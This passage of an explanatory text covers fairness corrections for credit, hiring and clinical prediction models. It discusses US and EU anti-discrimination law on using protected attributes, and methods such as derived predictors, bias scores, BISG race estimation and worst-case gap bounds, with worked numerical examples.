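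The same Act wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The text published by the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, lists guidance for disparate impact suits among the Act's purposes. Congress therefore kept employers liable for unjustified gaps while banning the simplest way to close them. The remaining option was to change the test. A later National Academies panel advised the Department of Labor to look for other selection methods that predicted performance better and had less adverse impact.

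### Using and collecting the attribute in US credit

Section 106 does not apply to lending, where the main federal statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). ECOA forbids discrimination on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues its implementing rules, Regulation B.

Section 1002.6(b) of Regulation B prohibits lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law permits or requires it. Separate cutoffs by race or sex are therefore normally illegal. Lenders may, however, use age in a statistically sound credit scoring system if the system does not count an older applicant's age against them.

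Lenders often cannot collect the attribute either. Section 1002.5 generally forbids them to ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. For loans to buy or refinance a main home, however, they must ask for race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor lenders. They may also ask as part of a voluntary *self-test* of their compliance, as long as they do not use the answers to decide on the loan.

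A mortgage lender may therefore have the records to fit a correction by race, but it generally can't use race when deciding on a new application. A credit card company usually lacks even the records. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to collect data about the owners of small businesses but, where feasible, bars the people who decide on a loan from seeing the owners' answers. According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB revised its rules on this data collection in 2026.

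Congress created an exception that lets lenders offer *special purpose credit programmes* to disadvantaged groups. Until the CFPB closed this option in 2026, such a programme could have given a for-profit lender a legal basis for offering easier terms based on race or sex, provided it met the other conditions.

### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII.

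The law on credit is less certain because ECOA does not contain the words "disparate impact". Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* to apply to lending. On 13 November 2025, the CFPB (2025) proposed removing that statement. The final rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, appeared on 22 April 2026 with an effective date of 21 July.

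NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) compares the old and new texts of the regulation. NCLC is a consumer advocacy group that opposes the new rule. Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply. For-profit lenders can no longer base special purpose programmes on race, colour, national origin or sex. If they use another protected attribute, they need evidence that each participant would otherwise be denied credit because of that attribute.

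These changes reduce a lender's legal reason to correct disparate impact and also restrict its means of doing so. But three other sources of law still matter:

- The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other home-related loans, allows disparate impact claims. The housing department's proposal of 14 January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation would not overturn that decision.
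- State law can impose disparate impact liability on credit cards and personal loans too. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unjustified disparate impact may violate state law.
- Courts can reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule, arguing that it conflicts with the statute and that the CFPB did not follow the required procedure.

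A lender operating nationally could therefore have to avoid unjustified disparate impact in its mortgage lending and, in some states, in its credit card lending, even though federal regulators reject that duty under ECOA. None of these sources gives the lender a general right to use race-specific cutoffs to meet that duty.

### Health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funds. In July 2022 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to apply this prohibition explicitly to clinical algorithms. Cary, Zink and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms* that the proposal did not specify how a hospital should comply.

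Cary and colleagues reviewed 109 articles for practical advice and found no agreement on a best method. One option was to change the threshold at which a model recommends action. Only seven articles compared techniques for reducing racial bias, and only one described a correction in clinical use.

The department's 2024 final rule (45 CFR 92.210) bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". It does not ban every tool that uses race, sex or another protected attribute as an input, but since May 2025 hospitals and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify such tools and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

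A derived predictor with separate cutoffs by race is itself a tool that uses race. A hospital that adopted one to reduce bias would have to consider whether the correction was discriminatory, and the rule gives no formula for deciding this. A cutoff might count as mitigation if it helps find sick patients in a badly served group. But a patient from another group who misses out on treatment at the same score might call it disparate treatment.

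Enforcement is also uncertain. Section 1557 relies partly on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars race discrimination by recipients of federal money. Courts disagree about whether patients can sue under section 1557 for disparate racial impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations.

### Data and decisions in the European Union

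EU law makes a similar distinction between *direct* and *indirect* discrimination, and it regulates the processing of sensitive data separately. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process *special categories* of data only on limited grounds. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 lets the provider of a high-risk AI system process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness generally count as high-risk. The permission applies only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be good enough. The provider must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

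These conditions suit fitting a derived predictor much better than running one. The predictor needs the group of every new applicant for as long as it is in use, so there is no obvious point at which the lender has finished correcting the bias and can delete the data. The permission in Article 10(5) also applies to providers, whereas a lender that buys a finished score is normally a *deployer*, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the provision with a new Article 4a, which would extend the permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models.

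Neither version permits decisions by group. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 bans direct discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in employment and in services available to the public. Member states may adopt *positive action* to compensate for disadvantage, but the directive does not authorise a private lender to create its own scheme. The 2023 directive on consumer credit is stricter about data and bars lenders from using special-category data when they assess whether a consumer can repay. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026.

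The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has also been wary of fixed rules based on sex. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women for posts where women were under-represented. In *Test-Achats* (2011), it struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported the difference. Neither case concerned equal error rates, so it remains open whether a court would accept them as a reason for separate cutoffs, though both rulings make that seem less likely.

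### Group differences through proxies

Some in-processing methods use A during training and produce a model that does not need it at runtime. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) calls these methods *disparate learning processes* and argues that they often treat groups differently, even though they appear to satisfy both legal theories by reducing the gap between groups and applying the same formula to everyone.

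When the other features fully encode the group, a group-blind model can make the same decisions as one that uses A. Lipton and colleagues argue that the group-blind model should then be no less legally suspect.

Usually the features reveal group membership only in part, and the results can be worse. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates for an employer that had hired solely on work experience. Women had about 5 years' experience on average and men 11, and women had longer hair. They trained a model to equalize hiring rates, but the model did not take sex as an input. It nearly equalized the rates by favouring long hair. Some short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule, and some long-haired men with less experience gained jobs.

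They found a milder version in data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Real admission rates for men and women were almost equal, so they created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The features predicted sex only slightly better than chance, but the group-blind correction still tended to help applicants whose features resembled women's and hurt those whose features resembled men's. Five of the 43 people who lost a place were women.

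Separate cutoffs avoid this problem because they preserve the ranking within each group. If the score is the true probability of the outcome given all the features and A, they are also the most accurate way to reduce a gap in selection rates. As with equal opportunity, any other rule with the same selection rates would select some people over higher scorers in their own group, so a group-blind rule can at best match the accuracy of separate cutoffs.

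Lipton and colleagues compared the two approaches on five public datasets. The table gives one group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other's, with both approaches at the same accuracy.

| Dataset and attribute | Group-blind training | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing, marital status | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default, sex | 85% | 100% |
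| Staff turnover, marital status | 69% | 100% |
| Customer turnover, marital status | 84% | 100% |

The experiment tested only one group-blind method, which relied on an approximation, so the size of the advantage may differ for other such methods. The proof is more general, but it concerns gaps in selection rates and false positive rates, and Lipton and colleagues say their results do not directly apply to equal opportunity.

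Group-blind training also gives developers a reason to add features that predict group membership but are unrelated to the outcome. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the criticism to the incentives such a model creates once it is in use. In the hiring example, candidates could improve their chances by growing their hair. The paper warns that the model could amplify the injustices it is meant to reduce.

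### The legal replies

A lawyer could still distinguish the two methods by citing *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better than black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

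Training a model under a fairness condition resembles designing a test, while changing the cutoffs afterwards looks more like changing the test's results. Lipton and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Pauline Kim, acknowledge that group-blind methods fit well with *Ricci* on this reading. The analogy is imperfect because a developer can retrain a model after seeing its results, and updating a model already in service both redesigns it and changes people's results.

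Intent also matters, because disparate treatment includes deliberate discrimination through proxies, such as literacy tests for voters. The CFPB's 2026 commentary on Regulation B applies the same principle to neutral criteria that act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected attribute.

That wording could apply to group-blind training. A developer who adds a penalty to raise women's approval rates intends to help women, and if the trained model gives more weight to features that women tend to have, those features may be proxies under the rule. The developer could answer that each feature also predicts repayment and that reducing a disparity is different from seeking an advantage for one sex. It is unsettled which argument would win. Training that ignores A is less open to this charge, but it does nothing deliberate to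 close the gap.

Lipton and colleagues distinguish the technical term *treatment disparity* from the legal term *disparate treatment* because disparate treatment is illegal by definition, whereas the legal status of using A in a model is debated. They think policymakers could reason about openly stated cutoffs more easily than about a training penalty. In hiring, however, section 106 explicitly bans different cutoffs, with no exception for greater accuracy or openness.

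## Correcting when the sensitive attribute is missing or wrong

Because the law stops many lenders from asking about race, a lender that wants to correct its decisions may have poor records of A or none at all. What it can still do depends on its situation:

- *Errors in A.* The fitting data give everyone a group, but some entries are wrong.
- *A known only at fitting.* The fitting data include A, but new applicants don't state their group.
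- *Estimated A.* The lender guesses each person's group from other information, such as name and address.
- *A never known.* The lender has neither records nor estimates of A.

### Errors in the fitting data

Awasthi and colleagues studied what happens when someone fits the standard equalized odds correction to records that list some people's groups incorrectly, then applies it to people whose groups are recorded correctly. An employer might do this if it fitted the correction to third-party data but could check each job applicant's group.

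The second lender's yes-or-no predictions had false and true positive rates of (0.2, 0.6) in group *a* and (0.1, 0.7) in group *b*. Suppose a random 20% of the group labels in its fitting data are swapped. Of the 500 repayers recorded in group *a*, 400 belong there and 100 belong to group *b*, so the recorded true positive rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62. The same mixing gives recorded rates of (0.18, 0.62) for group *a* and (0.12, 0.68) for group *b*. The recorded gap between the groups is 0.06 for both rates, while the true gap is 0.1.

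The linear program leaves group *a*'s predictions unchanged. In group *b*, it keeps a "yes" with probability 0.871 and changes a "no" to "yes" with probability 0.086, which would equalize both rates across the recorded groups. Applied to the real members of group *b*, these probabilities give rates of about (0.164, 0.636). Group *a*'s rates are still (0.2, 0.6), so the groups differ by 0.036 in each rate.

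| Labels swapped | Gap in the fitting data | True gap after correction | Wrong decisions in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 | 600 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.017 | 583 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.036 | 564 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.10 | 500 |
| All | 0.10, reversed | 0.167 | 567 |

If half the labels are swapped, the two recorded groups are identical mixtures of the two true groups, so the correction does nothing. If all the labels are swapped, perhaps because someone mixed up two codes, the lender worsens its predictions for the group that already had less accurate predictions.

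Awasthi and colleagues proved that the correction can't widen either gap if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same outcome and true group, errors in the recorded group must be unrelated to the prediction. Second, for each outcome, the share of group *a* with a wrong label plus the share of group *b* with a wrong label must not exceed 1, and neither share may equal 1. The remaining gap is then at most the original gap multiplied by

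F = P(A = b | recorded as a, Y = y) + P(A = a | recorded as b, Y = y)

For equal groups and random swaps at rate γ, F is 2γ, so the bound for 20% swaps is 0.04, close to the 0.036 in the example. F is much larger when one group is small. If group *b* makes up 10% of repayers, 20% swaps give an F of 0.72, because most of the people recorded in group *b* belong to group *a*.

The first condition matters because errors in the recorded group that are related to the prediction can exaggerate a gap instead of shrinking it. In the paper's counterexample, two equal groups have true positive rates of 65% and 60%, and nobody who would default gets a "yes". Of the first group's repayers who were refused, 15% are wrongly recorded as members of the second group, and all other records are correct. This affects only about 5% of the first group's repayers, but it raises that group's recorded rate to 69%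 and lowers the other's to 57%. To close this apparent 12-point gap, the correction keeps only 83% of the first group's "yes" predictions. The first group's true rate falls to 54%, so it goes from 5 points ahead to 6 points behind.

Errors in the group labels are plausibly random when the labels and the predictions rest on unrelated information. Awasthi and colleagues give the example of a lender that guesses race from surnames and predicts creditworthiness from income. But the lender can't confirm that the errors are random without knowing the true groups of at least some people.

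They also tested the method on the drug-use records of 1,885 people, predicting gender from two personality traits with a 40% error rate. For amphetamines, the correction still reduced the gaps in true positive rates from 0.085 to 0.076 and in false positive rates from 0.106 to 0.065. For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates grew from 0.052 to 0.073, an increase they attributed to small samples. On income data, they broke the first condition by changing labels only for people the model had misclassified, and the gap grew sharply even at moderate error rates.

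It may be better to leave a doubtful group label blank than to guess. *FairSplit* (2026), which describes a training method, reports a 53-point gap in selection rates on face images without correction. The method reduced the gap to 28 points when 30% of the group labels were missing, but did not reduce it when 30% were wrong.

### Estimating race from name and address

The best-known way to estimate race in the United States is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG). Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

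P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the same product summed over all races)

The first factor comes from census tables of surnames. The second is the share of a race's population that lives in the area. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are black and half are white, and an area is home to 0.01% of the country's black population and 0.002% of its white population. Someone with that surname who lives there is black with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.002), or 83%. A newer version of the method also uses first names.

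The BISG formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails when relatives live near each other. *STRATA* (2025) cites an overall error rate of 15.1% for BISG on Florida voter records and notes that it often classifies members of racial minorities in affluent areas as white.

That pattern is a problem for a lender because richer people tend to have higher credit scores. Black repayers whom BISG mistakes for white are therefore probably more likely to get a loan than other black repayers. This would violate Awasthi and colleagues' first condition, and the correction could overshoot, as in their counterexample.

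US regulators have used BISG to measure disparities, for example in the 2013 case against the car lender Ally Bank, but it can be inaccurate even for this purpose. Xin and colleagues cite mortgage studies in which it exaggerated racial gaps and loan studies in which it understated them. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the usual estimate is biased unless the outcome is unrelated to race among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics.

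Using BISG to make decisions is more demanding than using it to measure gaps, because one wrong guess can give an applicant the wrong cutoff. The lender would also need every applicant's name and address at runtime. Counterexamples in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) show that equal treatment of the estimated groups does not guarantee equal treatment of the real ones.

### Bounding the worst case

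Suppose a lender knows its customers' outcomes but not their groups, while another organisation has data on groups but not outcomes. Nobody can calculate the lender's true gap, because nobody has A and Y for the same people. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, by Bharti, Yi and Sulam, shows how large the gap could be. The second organisation trains a model to estimate A from the features and reports its error rate in each direction. The lender then applies the model to its own customers.

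For example, a lender has 2,000 customers. The model puts 500 repayers in each group, and the lender approved 300 from each. The model is wrong about the group of 2% of all customers, or 40 people, with 20 errors in each direction. In the worst case, all 40 are repayers, and the lender approved the 20 wrongly placed in group *a* and refused the 20 wrongly placed in group *b*. The lender would then have approved 280 of the 500 repayers who are truly in group *a* (56%) and 320 of the 500 truly in group *b* (64%). Group estimates that are 98% accurate can therefore show no gap when the true gap is 8 percentage points.

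When the errors are balanced, the smallest gap the lender can guarantee is

(U / 2) × (1/r(a) + 1/r(b))

where U is the model's error rate and r(g) is the share of all customers who repay and whom the model places in group *g*. Here this is 0.01 × (4 + 4) = 0.08. An error rate of 15%, like that of BISG in Florida, would give 60 points, which is hardly a guarantee at all. The worst case is very unlikely, since every misclassified customer would have to be a repayer, but the lender's data can't rule it out.

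If the errors are unbalanced, equal rates for the estimated groups no longer give the best guarantee. Suppose the model wrongly puts 40 members of group *a* in group *b* and makes no other mistakes. If all 40 are repayers, group *a* really has 540 repayers and group *b* has 460.

| | Approved in *a* | Approved in *b* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender refused all 40 | 300/540 = 55.6% | 300/460 = 65.2% | *b* ahead by 9.7 points |
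| The lender approved all 40 | 340/540 = 63.0% | 260/460 = 56.5% | *a* ahead by 6.4 points |

The lender can reduce the larger of these two gaps by approving slightly fewer of the repayers whom the model places in group *b*, 58.5% instead of 60%. The true gap is then at most about 8 points in either direction. Bharti and colleagues build this into the linear program of Hardt and colleagues. They use estimated groups and replace the condition of equal rates with one that centres the range of possible gaps on zero. (The program as printed reverses the sign of the difference between the two error rates in two denominators. The version in their second theorem is correct.)

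The method also requires each estimated group to contain at least as many approvals as people wrongly assigned to the group, and at least as many refusals. The lender can check this from its own data. In a test on Californian health insurance data, the requirement was not met for false positive rates because the original model made so few false positives.

On chest X-rays from a public dataset of 65,240 patients, a model estimated sex with an error rate of 2.3%. Bharti and colleagues' correction reduced the worst possible gap in true positive rates from about 0.10 to 0.06. Because the dataset also recorded sex, they could measure the true gap, which was smaller when they simply equalized the rates of the estimated groups than when they used their correction. Their method makes most sense for someone who has to certify a maximum gap, since it doesn't necessarily bring the actual gap closest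 to zero.

### The bias score

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, deal with a lender that has A in its fitting data but not for new applicants. They start from a model that predicts "yes" when the probability of repayment exceeds 0.5, and decide which predictions to reverse. Their *bias score* measures how much reversing a prediction would narrow the gap between groups, relative to how much accuracy it would cost. For demographic parity it is

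± [P(a | X) / P(a) − P(b | X) / P(b)] / (2c − 1)

with a plus sign if the prediction is "yes" and a minus sign if it is "no". P(a | X) is the probability that someone with features X is in group *a*, estimated by a second model, and P(a) is the group's share of the population. The denominator measures confidence, with c the probability that the original prediction is right.

Suppose the groups are the same size and group *a* has the higher approval rate.

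| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Prediction | Chance of being in *a* | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.8 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.45 | No | 0.2 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |

With a threshold of 5, the lender refuses applicant 1 and approves applicant 3. Applicant 2 probably belongs to group *a* too, but refusing someone so likely to repay would reduce accuracy too much. Refusing applicant 4 would not narrow the gap.

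To find the threshold, the lender takes a set of records that includes A and tries each person's bias score as the threshold. It keeps the most accurate one that brings the gap within an allowed limit. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule based on X alone that meets the limit is more accurate.

Equal opportunity also needs only one threshold. Its formula replaces P(a | X) with the probability that the person is in group *a* and would repay, and P(a) with the share of the population for whom both are true. The terms for group *b* change in the same way.

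Equalized odds needs two bias scores, s₀ for the gap among defaulters and s₁ for the gap among repayers. The lender reverses a prediction when

w₀·s₀ + w₁·s₁ > 1

and chooses the two weights by searching for the most accurate pair that satisfies the limit. In simulated data, tightening the limit from 0.15 to 0.01 restored some predictions that the looser rule had reversed. This means there is no fixed ranking of predictions from most to least unfair under equalized odds.

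A bias-score rule needs the features X at runtime, so it is not a derived predictor in the 2016 sense. Someone in group *b* may lose a loan because their features resemble group *a*'s, much like the short-haired women in the hiring simulation of Lipton and colleagues. If the features determine A exactly, the rule becomes a set of ordinary group-specific cutoffs.

When the sensitive attribute A is unknown, Xian and Zhao let the cutoff vary with the estimated proportion of each group among people with the same features as the applicant. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this to several sensitive attributes, using a weighted sum of the probabilities that a person belongs to each group.

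A lender that buys credit scores may still be able to use the bias score for demographic parity. It could rescale the purchased score into a probability of repayment and estimate each applicant's group from its own application forms, since separate parties can train the repayment and group models.

Poor estimates of A matter less here than in the method of Bharti and colleagues. Chen and colleagues showed that under demographic parity, poor estimates reduce accuracy, while the amount by which the gap exceeds its limit depends on the number of records used to set the threshold. Those records contain people's real groups, so the lender measures the real gap when it picks the threshold.

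The method doesn't reliably keep the gaps within the limit when it has few records for setting the threshold. On COMPAS, Chen and colleagues had only 1,056 such records, and the gaps on new defendants were often well above the limit. The method did better on a set of 200,000 face images, where the task was to predict whether a face had been labelled attractive and the sensitive attribute was sex. It reduced the larger of the two error-rate gaps from 23.8 points to 4.0, while accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.3%. The correction of Hardt and colleagues reached a similar gap, 3.8 points, but only 71.7% accuracy. The bias score itself probably doesn't explain much of this difference, because a photograph usually reveals a person's sex, and the best bias-score rule is then nearly the same as a rule based on score and group.

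### Averaging over both groups

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a method that never uses a person's actual group. It asks the existing model for two predictions, one with A set to each group, and averages them:

new score = ½ · [f(x, a) + f(x, b)]

If the model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying as a member of group *a* and 60% as a member of group *b*, the new score is 65% whichever group the applicant belongs to.

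Instead of the group label, the lender needs a model that takes A as an input, and it must be able to query that model twice with the applicant's other features, once for each value of A. A lender can't do this if it receives only one score per applicant, or if its model was built without A, as US credit models usually are when A is race.

CAFP ensures that changing A alone doesn't change the score. This is fairness through unawareness, achieved without retraining, and it doesn't guarantee demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. CAFP has an advantage over retraining without A, which would shift some of A's influence onto correlated features. Averaging doesn't change how the model uses those features.

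Arévalo and Oliva prove demographic parity only when the features are statistically independent of A. In that case, the features contain no redundant encodings of A, and any score computed from them alone would satisfy demographic parity, with or without averaging.

The CAFP paper also presents a theorem that the remaining gap in equalized odds is at most half the average difference between the model's two predictions. This can't be right, because a model that ignores A always gives two identical predictions, so the theorem would guarantee it equal error rates. The first lender's single cutoff ignores A, yet it approved 75% of repayers in one group and 50% in the other. The paper's claim that CAFP can't introduce new unfairness is also too strong. If a model uses A to make up for a score that underrates group *b*, averaging gives both groups the same adjustment and brings the gap back.

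Their experiments show that gaps usually remain. The table gives the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Data and model | Original | CAFP | Equalized odds correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | −0.096 | 0.008 | −0.002 |
| Income, random forest | −0.085 | −0.079 | −0.003 |
| Income, gradient boosting | −0.073 | −0.047 | 0.002 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | −0.203 | −0.131 | −0.002 |

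Even the 0.008 is hard to interpret. Arévalo and Oliva define the measure as an average of absolute differences, but their negative values show that they kept the signs, so two opposite gaps could cancel out. CAFP reduces accuracy much less than the equalized odds correction does, partly because it corrects much less. On COMPAS, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 66.6% to 66.5% with CAFP and to 62.0% with the equalized odds correction.

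### No group data at all

Without any information about A, a lender can't fit a correction for a particular group or check whether one worked. The alternatives are meant to protect every group above a certain size, and they generally require training a new model. A method by Hashimoto and co-authors (2018) minimizes the worst average loss over all populations that differ from the training data by no more than a set amount. A large enough minority is one such population, so the method limits that minority's loss without identifying its members. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) describes another approach, which aims for good performance on a vast set of subgroups, on the reasoning that any good proxy for A would be among them.

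A lender that could obtain the true groups of even a modest sample, for instance through a voluntary self-test, could measure the gap directly, check how often its estimates of A are wrong, or set a threshold on the bias score.

| Method | Needed at fitting | Needed at runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Standard derived predictor | Score or prediction, A, Y | Score or prediction, A, chance |
| The same, fitted with errors in A | Prediction, recorded A, Y, and labelling errors that meet the two conditions | Prediction, true A, chance |
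| Worst-case correction | Prediction, Y, estimated A, and the error rate of the estimates in each direction | Prediction, the data used to estimate A, chance |
| Bias score | Features, A, Y, predicted probabilities, and a model that estimates A (with Y for equal opportunity and equalized odds) | Features, predicted probability, and the same model |
| CAFP | Nothing | Features, and a model that accepts A as an input and can be queried once for each group |
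| Training without A | Features, Y, and the means to train a new model | Features |

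## When correcting a predictor is as good as retraining it

A lender that corrects an existing score saves the cost of training a new model, but it may give up accuracy. Hardt and colleagues proved that it gives up none if the score is *Bayes optimal*, meaning that it equals the true probability of repayment given all the features X and the group A:

R = P(Y = 1 | X, A)

According to Proposition 5.2 of the 2016 paper, if R is Bayes optimal, the best derived predictor that satisfies equalized odds has an expected loss no higher than that of any other rule that satisfies it, even one that uses the features in an arbitrary way. This result holds for any losses assigned to the two types of error. It also holds for equal opportunity, demographic parity and any other condition that depends only on the joint distribution of decisions, groups and outcomes.

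A Bayes optimal score usually needs correcting. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, showed that when groups repay at different rates and outcomes are partly unpredictable, a score close to the optimum must violate equalized odds. A gap in error rates is therefore not evidence that the score is a bad starting point.

### Redrawing the features

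The proof turns any fair rule into a derived predictor with the same error rates. Suppose 100 applicants in group *b* have a score of 0.7, and 60 of them are nurses and 40 are plumbers. Because the score is Bayes optimal, 70% of each occupation repay. If a fair rule approves all these nurses and refuses all these plumbers, it approves 42 repayers and 18 defaulters.

Now the lender ignores the real occupations. For each of the 100 applicants it draws an occupation at random, "nurse" with probability 60% and "plumber" with probability 40%, and applies the old rule to the occupation it drew. On average it approves 60 people, of whom 70% repay, which again makes 42 repayers and 18 defaulters. The new rule uses only the score, the group and chance. If the lender does the same at every score in both groups, all the error rates stay as they were, so the new rule is just as fair and just as cheap.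 (It isn't the same for the applicants, since some nurses lose loans and some plumbers gain them.)

This works because the features add no information about Y once the lender knows R and A. It also relies on Y being binary, so that one probability describes it completely. If people could repay on time, repay late or default, two applicants with the same average outcome could have different chances of default, so a single number would not be enough.

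Suppose instead that 80% of the nurses and 55% of the plumbers repay. The score of 0.7 is still calibrated for these 100 people, because 70 of them repay (48 nurses and 22 plumbers), but it is no longer Bayes optimal.

| Rule | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the nurses | 48 | 12 |
| Redraw occupations at random | 42 | 18 |

A derived predictor cannot tell the nurses from the plumbers, so it now makes six more bad loans and six fewer good ones.

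The score doesn't have to be a probability. A FICO score such as 620 works as well as a probability such as 0.82, provided that everyone in a group with the same score has the same true chance of repaying. The lender can then look up that chance from past outcomes. A derived predictor does worse when people in the same group have the same score but different chances of repaying.

### Nearly optimal scores

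Real scores are at best close to optimal. Theorem 5.6 of the 2016 paper limits how much this costs. If R* is the Bayes optimal score and the costs of errors are bounded, some fair derived predictor based on R satisfies

expected cost ≤ expected cost of the best fair rule + 2√2 · d(R, R*)

Here d is the *conditional Kolmogorov distance*. Each choice of group, outcome and cutoff gives two shares to compare. For repayers in group *b* and a cutoff of 0.6, these are the share of those people who score above 0.6 on R and the share who do so on R*. The distance is the largest difference between the two shares over all such choices.

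If the largest difference is between 66% and 70%, the distance is 0.04 and the bound is 2.83 × 0.04, or about 0.113. If each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, that means at most about 11 extra wrong decisions per 100 applicants.

The constant is larger than necessary for this purpose. If the lender applies the cutoffs that would be best for R* to R, each group's true and false positive rates move by at most 4 points. The lender can then equalize the groups again by giving both the higher of the two false positive rates and the lower of the two true positive rates. Both rates are still within 4 points of the best fair rule's, so the lender makes at most 4 extra wrong decisions per 100.

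Woodworth and colleagues used this equalizing step to prove a related result about yes-or-no predictions. If neither error rate differs between the groups by more than α, the correction adds at most α to the overall share of wrong decisions. The second lender's rates differed by 0.1, and its correction raised the share of wrong decisions from 25% to 30%. Correcting small gaps therefore adds few wrong decisions, however the seller built the predictor.

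Theorem 5.6 requires only that the distributions of the score and R* be close, so mistakes about individuals can cancel out. A lender can't calculate the distance between them without R*, which nobody has. The theorem therefore shows why a good score is a good starting point, but a lender can't use it to check whether its own score is good enough.

### An accurate predictor that cannot be corrected

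Woodworth and colleagues built an example in which correction ruins an almost perfect predictor. In a lending version of it, half of all applicants repay, and the only feature besides the group is X, whether the applicant has a steady job. The group matches the outcome for a share 1 − ε of people, and the job matches it for a share 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.05, 95% of repayers are in group *a* and 95% of defaulters are in group *b*. In both groups, 90% of repayers have a steady job and 90% of defaulters do not.

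Out of 2,000 applicants, that gives

| Group | Steady job | Would repay | Would default | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Yes | 855 | 5 | 0.994 |
| *a* | No | 95 | 45 | 0.679 |
| *b* | Yes | 45 | 95 | 0.321 |
| *b* | No | 5 | 855 | 0.006 |

The most accurate yes-or-no predictor approves everyone whose chance of repaying exceeds 0.5, which is all of group *a* and nobody in group *b*. It is wrong about 50 defaulters and 50 repayers, or 5% of applicants. It is also as unfair as a predictor can be, because every defaulter in group *a* gets a loan and no repayer in group *b* does.

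A derived predictor based on these predictions receives "yes" for everyone in group *a* and "no" for everyone in group *b*, so it has to give all members of a group the same chance of approval. Equalized odds requires that chance to be the same in both groups. The lender can only approve everybody, refuse everybody or approve each applicant at random with the same probability, and each option is wrong half the time.

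Yet a simple rule, approving exactly the people with steady jobs, is fair. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 10% in both groups, and only 10% of its decisions are wrong.

The lender can find this rule from the probabilities in the last column of the table. Cutoffs of 0.8 in group *a* and 0.2 in group *b* approve exactly the people with steady jobs. By Proposition 5.2, no fair rule does better. Having a steady job changes an applicant's probability but never moves it across 0.5, so the yes-or-no prediction omits the only information a fair rule could have used.

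How the seller trained the model therefore matters. Squared error and logistic loss, two common training objectives, are lowest on average when the model predicts the correct probability. A model can minimize an objective that counts only wrong decisions without distinguishing 0.994 from 0.679. The same is true of the *hinge loss*, which support vector machines minimize. In the example, the job rule has a hinge loss of 0.2, while the corrected version of the best hinge-loss predictor has a loss of 1.

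The damage is this severe because the group predicts repayment better than the job does, and repayment rates are far apart, at 95% and 5%. With ε = 0.2, the rates are 80% and 20%. The job rule then errs 40% of the time, and the correction still errs 50% of the time. Experiments would have to show whether real data come close to either case. Either way, a buyer that can choose between a seller's score and its yes-or-no decision should take the score.

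### A score from a restricted model

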